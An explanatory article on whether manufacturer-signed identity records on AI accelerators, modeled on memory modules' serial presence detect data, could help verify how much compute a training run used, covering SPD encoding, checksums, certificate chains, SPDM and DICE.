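# Self-describing hardware records for AI accelerators: could signed chip identities verify what a training run used?

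## What is the idea, and who would have to be convinced?

A self-describing hardware record is a small block of data, stored in a component, that identifies the component's type and maker. Memory modules in ordinary computers carry one, under a standard called serial presence detect (SPD). The computer reads the record at startup to detect its modules and choose their operating settings, according to *RAM SPD Issues*, a help page for the memory-testing program MemTest86. A similar record on the chips that train AI models might help outsiders establish which chips a developer used for a model, and from that estimate how much computation the training took. The amount matters legally because the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation.

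SPD records are unsigned. When *Memory Serial Presence Detect Decoder*, a program by Edelbrock, Zuckschwerdt and colleagues, reads an ordinary module, the integrity check it reports is a checksum, a number computed from the data. A checksum reveals accidental errors, but anyone who changes the data can compute a new one to match. A checksum is enough for a computer setting up its own memory, but an outsider with reason to doubt a chip's owner needs a stronger check. The obvious candidate is a digital signature from the manufacturer.

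A signed SPD-style record for AI accelerators is hypothetical, and no published scheme appears to use SPD as its template. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) collects 20 hardware mechanisms and rates their feasibility, and none of them is modeled on SPD. A few have a similar purpose, including chip registries and signed reports that a chip produces about its own state.

### A claim to check

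Suppose a developer says that it trained a model on 10,000 H100 accelerators for 30 days. An AI accelerator ("chip" for short) is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and the H100 is a widely used one from the American company Nvidia. A training run is the computation that produces or updates a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The size of a run is usually measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

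The developer's sentence contains neither figure, but it implies 7.2 million chip-hours. Anyone who knows the speed of an H100 and how much of that speed the run achieved can convert chip-hours into FLOP. The result will be wrong if the chips were really a slower model or if there were 15,000 of them.

The developer is the prover, the party that makes a claim about its computing. The verifier is whoever checks the claim, and at present there often isn't one. Ansari compared the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them. (The United States issued its reporting order in 2023, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025.) *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that self-reports may be unreliable because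 companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing.

The cloud operator, the company that runs the data center and rents out or assigns its accelerators, usually has better evidence than anyone else outside the developer. To bill a customer, it has to know which types of chip the customer had and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues think that operators could probably use such data to tell a large training run from other work, and to estimate its compute, without looking at the customer's code or data. Ansari rates the collection of these records as deployable now. However, each operator sees only its own machines, and a developer that owns its data center is its own operator, so its records are not independent evidence.

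People with no access to those records can still learn something from satellite images. The example cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a facility of around 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats that as roughly the size above which satellites find data centers reliably and below which detection might fail.

Sales records and company documents show who owns AI chips better than they show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so a broader search would presumably find more. Even a complete record of each chip's owner and location would not show what the chips computed.

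### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature lets a reader check who vouched for a piece of data and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. It uses the private key and the data to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the data. The test fails if someone changes even one character, and without the private key nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes. Accelerators already depend on signatures to check their firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a device with a feature named Secure Boot runs only firmware that bears the manufacturer's signature. A certificate is a signed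 statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. In a device certificate, the manufacturer vouches that a public key belongs to one particular chip, which holds the matching private key inside it, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer's key has grounds to trust the chip's. NVIDIA runs a public web service that provides certificates for this kind of check. A signature shows only that the holder of the key signed the data, so a manufacturer can still sign a false statement.

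### Four claims in one sentence

"We trained it on 10,000 H100s in our data center" sounds like a single claim. For each chip it contains four:

1. The chip is genuine: the named manufacturer made it.
2. The chip is of the stated type, here an H100.
3. The chip is in the stated data center.
4. The chip worked on this training run.

Of the four, an identity record (stored data that give a component's maker, type, serial number and specification) bears directly only on the first two. Recent disputes over Chinese developers and American export controls show how easily one of the four can be settled without the others.

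In February 2026 a US official told reporters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell is a newer generation than the H100, and the United States restricts its export to China. The official said the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia but declined to say how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The public had nothing to check these claims against, whether about the type of chip, its location or its use.

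In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided evidence on one of these points. A model's parameters start as random-looking numbers, and the exact numbers depend partly on the hardware that generates them. Will DePue, who wrote the report, recovered traces of those starting values from models with published parameters, then searched for the hardware configuration that would reproduce them. Six recent models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, matched Blackwell. For 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, the result matched the developer's statement every time.

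This is strong evidence about the type of chip that created the starting values. DePue says the match supports, but does not prove, the inference that the same type of chip did the training, and that it does not establish where the chips were. The evidence is much weaker on the number of chips, which DePue estimated from each model's size and training data. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the best estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 chips within a range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the older DeepSeek-V3, consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed. Still, the eightfold range for Kimi K3 leaves plenty of room for dispute. Individual serial numbers would narrow it if someone could tie them to the training run.

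Verifying a chip's location is a separate problem from verifying its identity, because chips can be moved. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarized a report, based on unnamed sources, that companies had installed Blackwell chips in data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them, and that the chips passed an inspection there before someone dismantled the installation and shipped them to China. Nvidia disputes this and promised to look into any credible tip, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*. If the report is true, the chips' identity records would not have changed during the move, because they were the same genuine Blackwells throughout. Ansari therefore lists location tracking as a separate mechanism, which works by timing a chip's replies to servers at known places.

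A training run doesn't change a chip's identity record, so the record can't show whether the chip trained the model or spent the month answering chatbot queries. A developer could also provide valid records for 10,000 chips and leave another 5,000 off its list. For a verifier worried that a run was larger than declared, that omission matters more than a forged record would.

### Who checks whom

The cloud operator normally has little to learn from these records, because it bought the chips, has their serial numbers in its inventory and installs the firmware. In most disputes about a training run, the operator provides evidence that another party needs.

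Sometimes the operator is the verifier. An operator that buys or leases hardware has to take the seller's word until it tests what arrived, so the seller is the prover. The same is true when an operator runs short of capacity and rents chips in another company's building for its own customers, since it may know no more about the machines than the customers do. Operators also have reason to check hardware they have long owned, because an intruder may have tampered with it. According to CNAS (2024), an American think tank, Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. That check covers a chip's present condition, which a fixed identity record does not include.

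Outside those cases, three relations matter, and they differ in how much the two sides distrust each other.

The mildest case of distrust is between a customer and a cloud operator. A developer that pays for 10,000 H100s wants to know that it got them, but it never sees the racks. A signed identity record would suit this case best, because the doubt is about the chips' authenticity and type, but the customer would have to be sure that the record came from the machine doing its work. Some customers want more assurance. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes users who hand over private data for training, or who depend on a provider's statement that it followed a declared procedure. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could give them cryptographic proof that a specified computation took place, without necessarily revealing the data involved. The obstacle is the time it takes. For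 models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of a light form of further training takes two to four minutes on a data-center chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for a whole training run, 30 days of training would need some 80 years of proving on the same hardware. An identity record needs almost no computation by comparison, but it establishes far less.

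Unlike a customer, a regulator checking a developer or an operator has the legal power to demand records and punish false ones. Heim and colleagues would have operators keep records on their customers and sometimes verify what those customers do, much as banks keep records and verify identities under money-laundering rules. The operator would then act as a verifier when dealing with the developer and as a prover when dealing with the regulator. This arrangement is much less useful when the developer and operator are the same firm or close partners, which is common at the frontier. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to such firms so that a company could not escape them by classing its computing as internal use.

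Regulators also ask about more than hardware. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license where advanced chips are in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. In its overview, quoted in Wright's *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (2026), the department names the training of advanced models as the target. To apply such a rule, an official has to know who is renting the chip, and an identity record written at the factory cannot contain the name of a later renter.

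A regulator may also have to deal with several provers for one developer. The US government says that Moonshot AI both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Moonshot would hold the inventory for the machines it bought, and foreign companies would hold it for those it rented.

Distrust is greatest between states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes as its hardest case a prover and a verifier that are rival states with the best offensive hacking abilities in the world. It counts verification as successful if any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and if the checking equipment does not make the inspected site less secure. Petrie and Aarne write that a cloud operator can serve as a trusted intermediary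 in domestic regulation, but that two rival states may find no organization that both would allow to look so deeply into their AI programs.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide a state's task in two. It has to confirm that the other side has described its declared uses of large-scale compute accurately, and that there are no undeclared uses. Identity records could help with part of each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines compute accounting, in which operators add up the verified uses of their chips and compare the total with what those chips could have done. The comparison depends on a correct list of chips and their types. Signed records would make that list harder to falsify, but they would not help find chips that the other side never listed. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds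 of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner, enough for dozens of clusters the size of the one in the example.

A state would also have to decide whether to trust the signer. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any check that relies on features built into the chip. Nvidia's signature might satisfy a customer in Texas or a regulator in Brussels, but the Chinese government could reasonably ask what an American company might sign under pressure from Washington.

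## What does a memory module's SPD record contain, and why do computers trust it?

Ordinary computers have relied on SPD records since the mid-1990s, although the records carry no signature. A memory module is a small circuit board that holds several memory chips and plugs into a slot on the computer's main board. Its SPD record describes how the chips are organized and how quickly they respond, which the computer needs in order to use them properly. The record also has room for the maker's code, a part number, a date and a serial number. Computers depend on the technical figures at every startup but can run without these identity entries, which were standardized with much less care.

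### From four pins to a kilobyte

The earliest computer memory needed no description, because manufacturers soldered it in place and configured everything in advance. According to Delvare's *Marvels of Memory Auto-configuration*, the replaceable modules of the 1980s had 30 contacts, none of them free to carry information about the module, so the computer had to probe its memory at every startup or the user had to enter the settings by hand.

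The 72-contact modules of the 1990s used four pins to describe the module, a method called parallel presence detect. The maker grounded each pin or left it unconnected. Two pins gave the module's size and two gave its access time, the delay before requested data arrive. Two pins have only four possible combinations, but modules came in seven sizes from 1 to 64 megabytes (MB), so one combination meant either 4 MB or 64 MB. Similarly, one combination of the access-time pins meant either 50 or 100 nanoseconds. Later versions added a fifth, a sixth and a seventh pin. In Delvare's view, that didn't solve the problem, because each new detail required more pins and computers still had to probe.

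JEDEC, which sets standards for the microelectronics industry, had another reason to change the method. A module's shape stays in use while new kinds of memory appear, and JEDEC's *Serial Presence Detect Standard, General Standard* points out that the shape's designer often can't predict them. The solution was to store the description in a small chip on the module and have the computer read it one bit at a time, so that a longer description takes more time to read but needs no more pins. The chip is an EEPROM (electrically erasable programmable read-only memory), which is rewritable and keeps its contents without power.

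Serial presence detect (SPD) arrived in the mid-1990s with the 168-contact DIMM (dual in-line memory module). In 1998 Intel tightened the rules in PC100, its specification for 100-megahertz memory. Intel's *PC SDRAM Serial Presence Detect (SPD) Specification* (1999) largely follows JEDEC's text and adds two bytes for Intel's own use.

The EEPROM originally held 256 bytes, which was enough for SDRAM (synchronous dynamic random-access memory, which works in step with a clock) and its three faster successors, DDR, DDR2 and DDR3. Delvare counts 101 bytes in use for SDRAM and 129 for DDR3. DDR4 needed up to 328, so JEDEC doubled the size to 512 bytes. DDR5, the current generation, has 1,024 bytes inside a more complex chip called the SPD5118 hub. JEDEC announced the hub in 2022 together with version 1.1 of JESD400-5, the standard for the contents of the DDR5 record.

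JEDEC revises that standard about once a year. The October 2025 revision, JESD400-5D (version 1.4), added codes for faster modules and for a new compact module type, and JEDEC also expanded the error-logging information for one kind of server module. Low-power memory has its own SPD standard, which JEDEC (2026) updated in March. Killian (2026), in *JEDEC Previews DDR6 With 4X Bandwidth, Smaller Sticks*, calls the upcoming DDR6 "quite a departure" from DDR5.

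### What happens at power-on

When a computer turns on, its firmware starts from separate storage because the main memory isn't ready yet. The firmware then has to read the EEPROM on each module over a bus, a set of shared wires with one for a clock signal and one for data.

All the modules share the same two wires, so the firmware tells them apart by address. Three other pins on each module set part of its EEPROM's address. Each slot connects these pins in a different pattern of zeros and ones, and the eight possible patterns allow for eight modules. To read a byte, the firmware sends the slot's address and the byte's position, and the EEPROM returns the contents. Each byte takes nine clock cycles, eight for its bits and one for an acknowledgement. At 80 kilohertz, the fastest clock in Intel's specification, reading a full 256-byte record takes about 30 milliseconds.

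DDR4 made the SPD record harder to read. A computer selects each byte by a one-byte address, which can distinguish only 256 positions, but the new EEPROM had 512. JEDEC therefore divided the EEPROM into two 256-byte pages and defined a command for switching between them, which goes to every module at once. A module acknowledges the command by pulling the shared data wire low, and the wire goes low even if only one module responds. Delvare, who calls the design "fast but fragile," notes that the computer therefore can't be sure every module has switched.

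The firmware then decodes the bytes. The memory type matters most, because the meaning of many later bytes depends on it. The firmware uses the organization entries to work out the module's size, and the timing entries to work out how long to wait between the steps of a read or write. It loads these values into the memory controller, the circuit that sends every read and write request to the memory chips. If a delay is too short, the controller may read data before it is ready. Once the controller is set, the computer can use its main memory and load its operating system.

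Delvare, who wrote the Linux driver for DDR4 EEPROMs, describes access to the SPD record from Linux as optional but useful for diagnosing badly matched modules, planning an upgrade and keeping an inventory. Keeping an inventory makes the most use of the identity entries and is the closest of the three to what a verifier would want from an AI accelerator.

The EEPROM has no data connection to the memory chips it describes. In Delvare's wiring diagram, it takes its power from the module, while its data lines go to the shared bus and its address lines go to the slot. It can't measure the chips, so the description is accurate only if the manufacturer wrote the right record to the right board.

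### One record, byte by byte

Texas Instruments' *Serial Presence Detect Technical Reference* (1998) prints the complete record of one early SDRAM module, the TM2SR64EPU-12A. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255, which engineers usually write in hexadecimal, a notation with sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and then A to F. The left digit counts sixteens, so hexadecimal 61 is 6 × 16 + 1, or 97. These are the main entries:

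| Bytes | Entry | Contents (hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Memory type | 04 | SDRAM |
| 3 | Row address bits | 0B | 11 |
| 4 | Column address bits | 09 | 9 |
| 6 | Data width | 40 | 64 bits |
| 9 | Shortest clock cycle | C0 | 12.0 nanoseconds |
| 17 | Banks in each memory chip | 02 | 2 |
| 31 | Capacity | 04 | 16 MB |
| 63 | Checksum of bytes 0–62 | 07 | 7 |
| 64–71 | Maker's code | 97, then zeros | Texas Instruments |
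| 73–90 | Part number | 54 4D 32 and so on | TM2SR64EPU-12A |
| 93–94 | Date of manufacture | 05 61 | Week 5 of 1997 |
| 95–98 | Serial number | Differs for each module | Set by the maker |

Entries use different encodings. In byte 9, the left digit gives whole nanoseconds and the right digit gives tenths, so C0 means 12.0 nanoseconds. The part number is ordinary text with one byte per character, so 54 means the letter T. In byte 31, each of the eight bits stands for a different capacity.

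The entries on organization are enough to work out the capacity. A memory chip arranges its cells in grids called banks, and the controller picks out a location by its bank, row and column. Eleven bits can number 2,048 rows, and nine bits can number 512 columns. With two banks, and 64 bits (8 bytes) at each location, the module holds:

2,048 × 512 × 2 × 8 = 16,777,216 bytes

That is 16 MB, the same as in byte 31. If one of these entries were wrong, the two figures would probably differ.

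Modules that differ in speed and price can have nearly identical records. Intel's specification includes sample records for two 128 MB modules, one for a 100 MHz clock and one for a 133 MHz clock. Apart from the checksum, the records differ in only seven bytes, all of which encode timings. Byte 9, for example, is A0 (10.0 nanoseconds) for the slower module and 75 (7.5 nanoseconds) for the faster one.

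Intel's specification also marks each entry as required or optional. Nearly all the entries on organization and timing are required. Bytes 64 to 98 are all optional. They hold the maker's code, place of manufacture, part number, revision, date and serial number, so a module could meet the specification without naming its maker.

Even the makers who filled in these entries didn't always follow the standard. JEDEC's text puts the year in byte 93 and the week in byte 94, and encodes both so that their hexadecimal digits can be read as decimal. Texas Instruments put the week first and used plain binary numbers. A program that followed JEDEC's rule would read the date in the table as week 61 of the year 05. Intel still listed the date format as undecided in 1999. Such inconsistency would have been intolerable in a timing entry, but a nonsensical date doesn't affect how well a computer runs.

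### Maker codes and serial numbers

JEDEC assigned the code 97 to Texas Instruments. It maintains a list of manufacturers' codes, publication JEP106, for use in SPD records and anywhere else a product's maker has to be identified digitally. JEDEC charges $500 for a new code and normally emails it within 14 business days.

Any company can ask to join JEDEC's list of manufacturer codes, and the format has room for newcomers. Each code has seven data bits and a parity bit, which is set so that the total number of ones is odd. For example, hexadecimal 97 is 10010111 in binary, which has five ones. If one bit flips by accident, the number of ones becomes even, which reveals the error. Seven bits allow 128 patterns, of which 126 are available as codes. One of the other two, 7F, means that the code continues in the next byte, so the list can reuse the same 126 codes with 7F in front. The early SDRAM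 record has eight bytes for the code, more than most makers need.

Starting with DDR3, the record has one code for the company that assembled the module and another for the company that made its memory chips. These are often different companies, and a buyer may care about both.

A public list matches each maker code to a company, but finding a code in a particular EEPROM doesn't prove that the company wrote it there. Nothing in the format stops one company from using another's code.

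The serial number has four bytes, enough for about 4.3 billion values. JEDEC's standard lets each supplier assign these numbers using any scheme that keeps them unique. Texas Instruments, for example, used the first byte to identify the machine that tested the module. The other three bytes were a counter that started at zero, with room for about 16.8 million modules per machine. The company numbered all its modules this way regardless of type, so no two of them should share a serial number.

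Modules from different makers may well have the same serial number, since each maker chooses its own. A serial number therefore identifies a module only in combination with the maker's code, and some makers may also need the date and place of manufacture to tell their modules apart. The DDR3 standard defines these four fields together, nine bytes in all, as the "unique module identifier."

Even the full identifier is unique only if the maker numbers its modules carefully and nobody copies the record. Two modules with identical records could work in the same computer, because the firmware can distinguish them by slot without comparing serial numbers. A maker with good production records could say whether it ever issued a given number, but it could not tell from the number alone which of two modules was the original.

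### The checksum and its limits

The checksum in an early SPD record is a simple sum. The manufacturer adds up bytes 0 to 62, divides the total by 256 and stores the remainder in byte 63. JEDEC's standard gives an example in which byte 0 is 36, byte 1 is 254 and all the rest are zero:

36 + 254 = 290, and 290 ÷ 256 = 1 with remainder 34

The manufacturer stores 34. A computer that later reads the record repeats the calculation and compares its result with the stored value. In the Texas Instruments record, the first 63 bytes add up to 1,287, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 256, matching the value in byte 63.

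The checksum catches any accidental change to a single byte. If the 36 decays to 32, the total becomes 286 and the remainder 30, which doesn't match the stored 34. It misses errors that cancel out, such as one byte going up by 4 while another goes down by 4, and it misses two swapped bytes. If an accident scrambles the whole record at random, the checksum still has a 1 in 256 chance of matching.

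DDR3 and later generations use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) instead. The calculation treats the bytes as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the 16-bit remainder. Because the order of the bytes affects the result, a CRC normally detects a swap that a sum would miss. A randomly scrambled record has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

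Neither the checksum nor the CRC protects against deliberate changes. If someone changes byte 0 in JEDEC's example from 36 to 40, the new total is 294 and the new remainder is 38, so storing 38 in byte 63 makes the record pass. The CRC takes more arithmetic, but its formula is also public, so anyone can recompute it without the secret key that a signature would require.

The early checksum doesn't cover the identity entries. It stops at byte 62, and the maker's code begins at byte 64, so the checksum wouldn't detect an accidental change to the serial number. According to JEDEC, the DDR3 standard lets the manufacturer choose whether the CRC covers the module identifier in bytes 117 to 125, and one bit in byte 0 indicates the choice. In Samsung's *M471B5773DH0-CMA/CK0/CH9/CF8*, the published record of a 2-gigabyte laptop module, the CRC covers only bytes 0 to 116, which excludes the identifier.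 Excluding it lets a factory use the same CRC for every module of the same model and change only the identifier.

### Write protection

Early SPD records were writable by design. Some EEPROMs had a pin that could block writing, and Intel's specification called for wiring it so that writing stayed possible. This let computer makers add their own data. Texas Instruments filled only the first 128 bytes of its EEPROMs and left the remaining 128 to its customers, and JEDEC's standard likewise leaves them to the system integrator, the company that builds the computer.

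Later generations added write protection. Micron's *Memory Module Serial Presence-Detect* lists two JEDEC-standard types of 256-byte EEPROM, the EE1002 and EE1002A. The EE1002 has a reversible lock and a permanent lock that prevents any further changes to the first 128 bytes. In a DDR3 record, those bytes include the serial number but not the part number, which begins at byte 128.

DDR4 has no permanent lock. A manufacturer can write-protect each of the EEPROM's four 128-byte blocks separately, but the standard also provides a way to clear the protection from all four at once. In DDR5, a computer in normal operation can add protection to a block but can't remove it, although a test mode allows removal.

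On many newer computers, the firmware makes the EEPROM read-only after setting up the memory, so programs that run later can't alter the record.

These measures prevent a faulty or malicious program from damaging the record, which is the most likely danger in an ordinary computer. They are weaker against someone with physical access to the module, because some of the protection is designed to be removable. A permanent lock is stronger, but it also preserves any false entries already in the record.

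### Why an unsigned record has been good enough

A module's maker and its buyer both benefit from an accurate SPD record. The maker wants the module to work in as many computers as possible, and the buyer wants a computer that runs reliably. Both depend on the firmware having accurate figures when it sets up the module. A maker that understates the module's speed is selling it for less than it could, while one that overstates it can expect crashes, returns and a bad reputation. The main risk is therefore accidental error, which a checksum is a reasonable way to catch.

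Many mistakes in the record also show up in use. If it gives the wrong memory type or organization, the computer may not start. If it gives delays that are too short, the computer may crash or corrupt data. Other errors are harder to notice. A delay that is longer than necessary only makes the memory a little slower, and one that is slightly too short may cause trouble only when the module is hot, so manufacturers usually leave a margin. The record is more like a recommendation than a certificate, because many computers let their owners override it. Enthusiasts do this to set faster timings, which use up the margin.

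The buyer can check the stated capacity without trusting anyone. A test program such as MemTest86 writes values throughout the memory and reads them back, and a module smaller than its record states will fail. Before SPD existed, computers probed their memory to find its size. The record makes that probing unnecessary and adds detailed timing information that probing would be a poor way to find.

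None of this protects the identity entries. A false serial number doesn't crash a computer, and a memory test can't reveal who made a module. A module with the right organization and timings works the same whoever made it, so computers have had little need to check the maker. The record has a good reputation because ordinary use exposes errors in its other entries, but that reputation is little evidence that the serial numbers and maker codes are correct. A verifier of AI hardware would need those entries most.

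### When interests diverge

A dishonest seller doesn't share the buyer's interest in an accurate record. They could pass off an unknown maker's module as a well-known brand, or a slow module as a fast one, and supply a record that matches the label. A buyer who tests the module will catch a false capacity. A false speed is harder to catch if the module has enough margin to run at the higher setting for a while, and the buyer might never discover a false brand.

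Computer makers can use the EEPROM's spare bytes for their own purposes. HP's *Technical Reference Guide* for one of its desktop computers shows a Compaq header in bytes 128 to 131, followed by a unit serial number. According to the guide, the computer can use such data to detect mismatched serial numbers and warn an administrator of possible tampering. Texas Instruments' layout for an older kind of memory also has a place for the whole system's serial number.

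An owner with hundreds of machines can use these bytes to notice that someone has swapped a module. A vendor that wanted to sell its own modules at a higher price could also use them, by writing firmware that rejects any module without the expected entry. Competitors could get past this check by copying the entry, since it is unsigned, but the check would still use a record meant for compatibility to block compatible modules.

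The common interest disappears when a computer is supposed to protect its memory from someone who can alter the module. Published research has shown that a false SPD record could undermine a memory protection in AMD processors. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* reports that this finding led to security fixes worldwide. AMD rated the problem as medium severity in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*.

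## What would a signature add to such a record?

If a manufacturer signed an identity record, anyone could detect a later change to it, including a deliberate one that SPD's checksum would miss. The signature would not show that the record belongs to the chip it was read from. To show that, the chip has to hold a secret key and use it on request, which a simple EEPROM cannot do. The computer industry already has standards for chips that do this, and for signed lists of a computer's parts.

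### From a plain record to a signed one

Suppose each of the developer's 10,000 H100s carries an unsigned record in the style of SPD, with Nvidia's maker code, the chip type and a serial number. The verifier can count the records, look for repeated serial numbers and compare the list with invoices, which would expose careless mistakes. But whoever controls the chips could have written every record, so a verifier that doubts the developer's word has no more reason to trust the records.

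Now suppose that Nvidia signs each record once, at the factory, and stores the signature beside it. There would probably be room. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, and the record of a DDR5 memory module has 1,024. (Signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are much larger. The shortest in the ML-DSA standard takes 2,420 bytes.)

The verifier can now use Nvidia's public key to confirm that each record is exactly as Nvidia signed it. The developer can't edit the record of an A100, the H100's slower predecessor, to make it look like an H100, or make up a record for a serial number that Nvidia never issued.

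### The copying problem

The signature depends only on the data in the record. Anyone who can read a signed record can copy it with its signature, and the copy will pass the same test as the original. Someone could therefore copy a valid H100 record onto an A100.

A verifier that sees all the records together would notice two with the same serial number. But if the original chip is in a scrapyard or another country, the verifier would see that number only once.

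Electronic passports have the same problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, requires the passport's chip to hold signed data. According to ICAO's *Doc 9303*, checking the signature proves that the data are authentic and unchanged but does not rule out an exact copy. An inspector can also compare the chip's data with the printed page to show that the chip and booklet belong together, but a forger could copy both. A forger could likewise copy an accelerator's signed data along with the serial number printed on it.

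A country can prevent copying by issuing passports whose chips prove that they hold a private key. ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool System Requirements* describes the signature check as the minimum and leaves protections against cloning to the issuing state. Border officers can manage without these protections partly because they can compare the photograph with the traveler. The nearest equivalent for an accelerator is a speed test, which could expose an A100 mislabeled as an H100 but couldn't distinguish between two H100s.

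### A key that stays in the chip

In the stronger design, each chip has a device certificate and a private key that never leaves it. A check then has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. It also supplies its certificates.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the device certificate.
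4. The verifier checks who signed the device certificate, who signed that signer's certificate, and so on up to the manufacturer's root certificate.
5. The verifier checks that nobody has revoked (withdrawn) any certificate in this chain.

The random number prevents anyone from recording one answer and replaying it later. The certificates form a chain because a manufacturer normally uses its root key only to certify a few intermediate keys, which it then uses to sign device certificates. The root certificate is usually signed with its own key, which proves nothing by itself, so the verifier must already have the certificate from a trusted source.

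With a signature, an A100 can't pass as an H100 by presenting a copied certificate, because it doesn't have the H100's private key. Signatures from 10,000 different keys are good evidence that at least 10,000 certified chips exist, but they don't show where the chips are or whether there are more.

| Design | What the verifier learns | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain record | What somebody wrote in the record | Who wrote it and whether it is true |
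| Signed record | The manufacturer signed it and nobody has changed it | Which device it is on |
| Key held in the chip | A device with a certified key has just answered | Where the device is, what it has computed and how many others there are |

### SPDM, a protocol for asking

The industry's protocol for this exchange is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which is unrelated to SPD despite the similar name. The industry association DMTF publishes it as the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), now at version 1.4. One common use is inside a single computer, where a management controller might query a hard drive or an accelerator.

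The two sides first agree on a version of the protocol, the features they both support and the algorithms they will use. The requester then asks for digests, which are short fingerprints of the device's certificate chains, so it can skip downloading a chain it already has. Next it fetches any certificates it needs and sends the challenge. The random part of the challenge has at least 64 bits, or about 18 billion billion possible values. The device signs a transcript of the earlier messages along with the challenge, so the check also fails if someone has tampered with the negotiation.

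The requester can then ask for measurements, which are usually hashes (fingerprints) of the device's firmware and settings. When the device signs these in response to a fresh request, it produces an attestation, a report on its current state as well as its identity. The measurements can show whether the device is in a debugging mode that might expose its keys. DMTF advises against trusting a device in that mode.

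A product that supports SPDM may still be of little use to a verifier. The specification requires a device to respond to the opening negotiation, but certificates, challenges and measurements are all optional. It also leaves creating and installing keys to the manufacturer. DMTF "strongly" recommends a unique key for each device but doesn't require one. If chips shared keys, the verifier couldn't count chips by counting keys.

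### DICE, a way to make the keys

A key stored on a chip can identify a device, but a verifier may also want to know that the device's firmware is genuine. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) makes a device's keys depend on both the device's identity and its firmware. It is meant for components without a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores keys in many laptops and servers.

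The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what happens each time the device resets. DICE computes a hash of the first firmware that is about to run and combines it with a secret unique to the device:

identifier = HMAC(device secret, hash of the first firmware)

HMAC is a standard one-way function, so nobody can work backward from the identifier to the secret. DICE then cuts off access to the secret until a later reset, erases any traces of it from memory, and passes the identifier to the firmware, which can use it to generate keys. According to Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, the central rule is that software that can change must never have access to the device secret.

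If someone replaces the first firmware with a malicious version, the hash and the identifier both change, so the malicious version can't generate the keys that the genuine one used. A legitimate security patch has the same effect, which makes it harder for a verifier to recognize the same chip from month to month.

SPDM allows for this by letting a device have a permanent key that certifies its changeable ones. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how this works on BlueField-3, a network processor with a chain of six certificates. Three come with the firmware image, and Nvidia installs the fourth in write-protected memory during production. The device generates the last two at every startup. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward.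 The device signs its measurements with the key from the last certificate, so a verifier that follows the chain back to Nvidia checks the device's identity and its firmware together.

DICE doesn't measure its own code. Some manufacturers can update that code, and the update normally leaves the identifier unchanged, so a verifier has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

### A signed parts list

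The closest existing equivalent to a signed SPD record is a platform certificate, in which a computer's manufacturer signs a list of its components. An entry can give a component's maker, model and serial number, and the buyer compares the list with the computer they receive. The Trusted Computing Group released version 2.1 of the certificate format in January 2026.

Counterfeiting is one reason to sign a hardware record. *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023), an industry white paper, cites an estimate that counterfeit hardware costs the industry about $250 billion.

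A platform certificate avoids the copying problem by naming a key inside the computer, usually in its TPM. Someone could copy the list to another machine, but that machine's TPM would have a different key.

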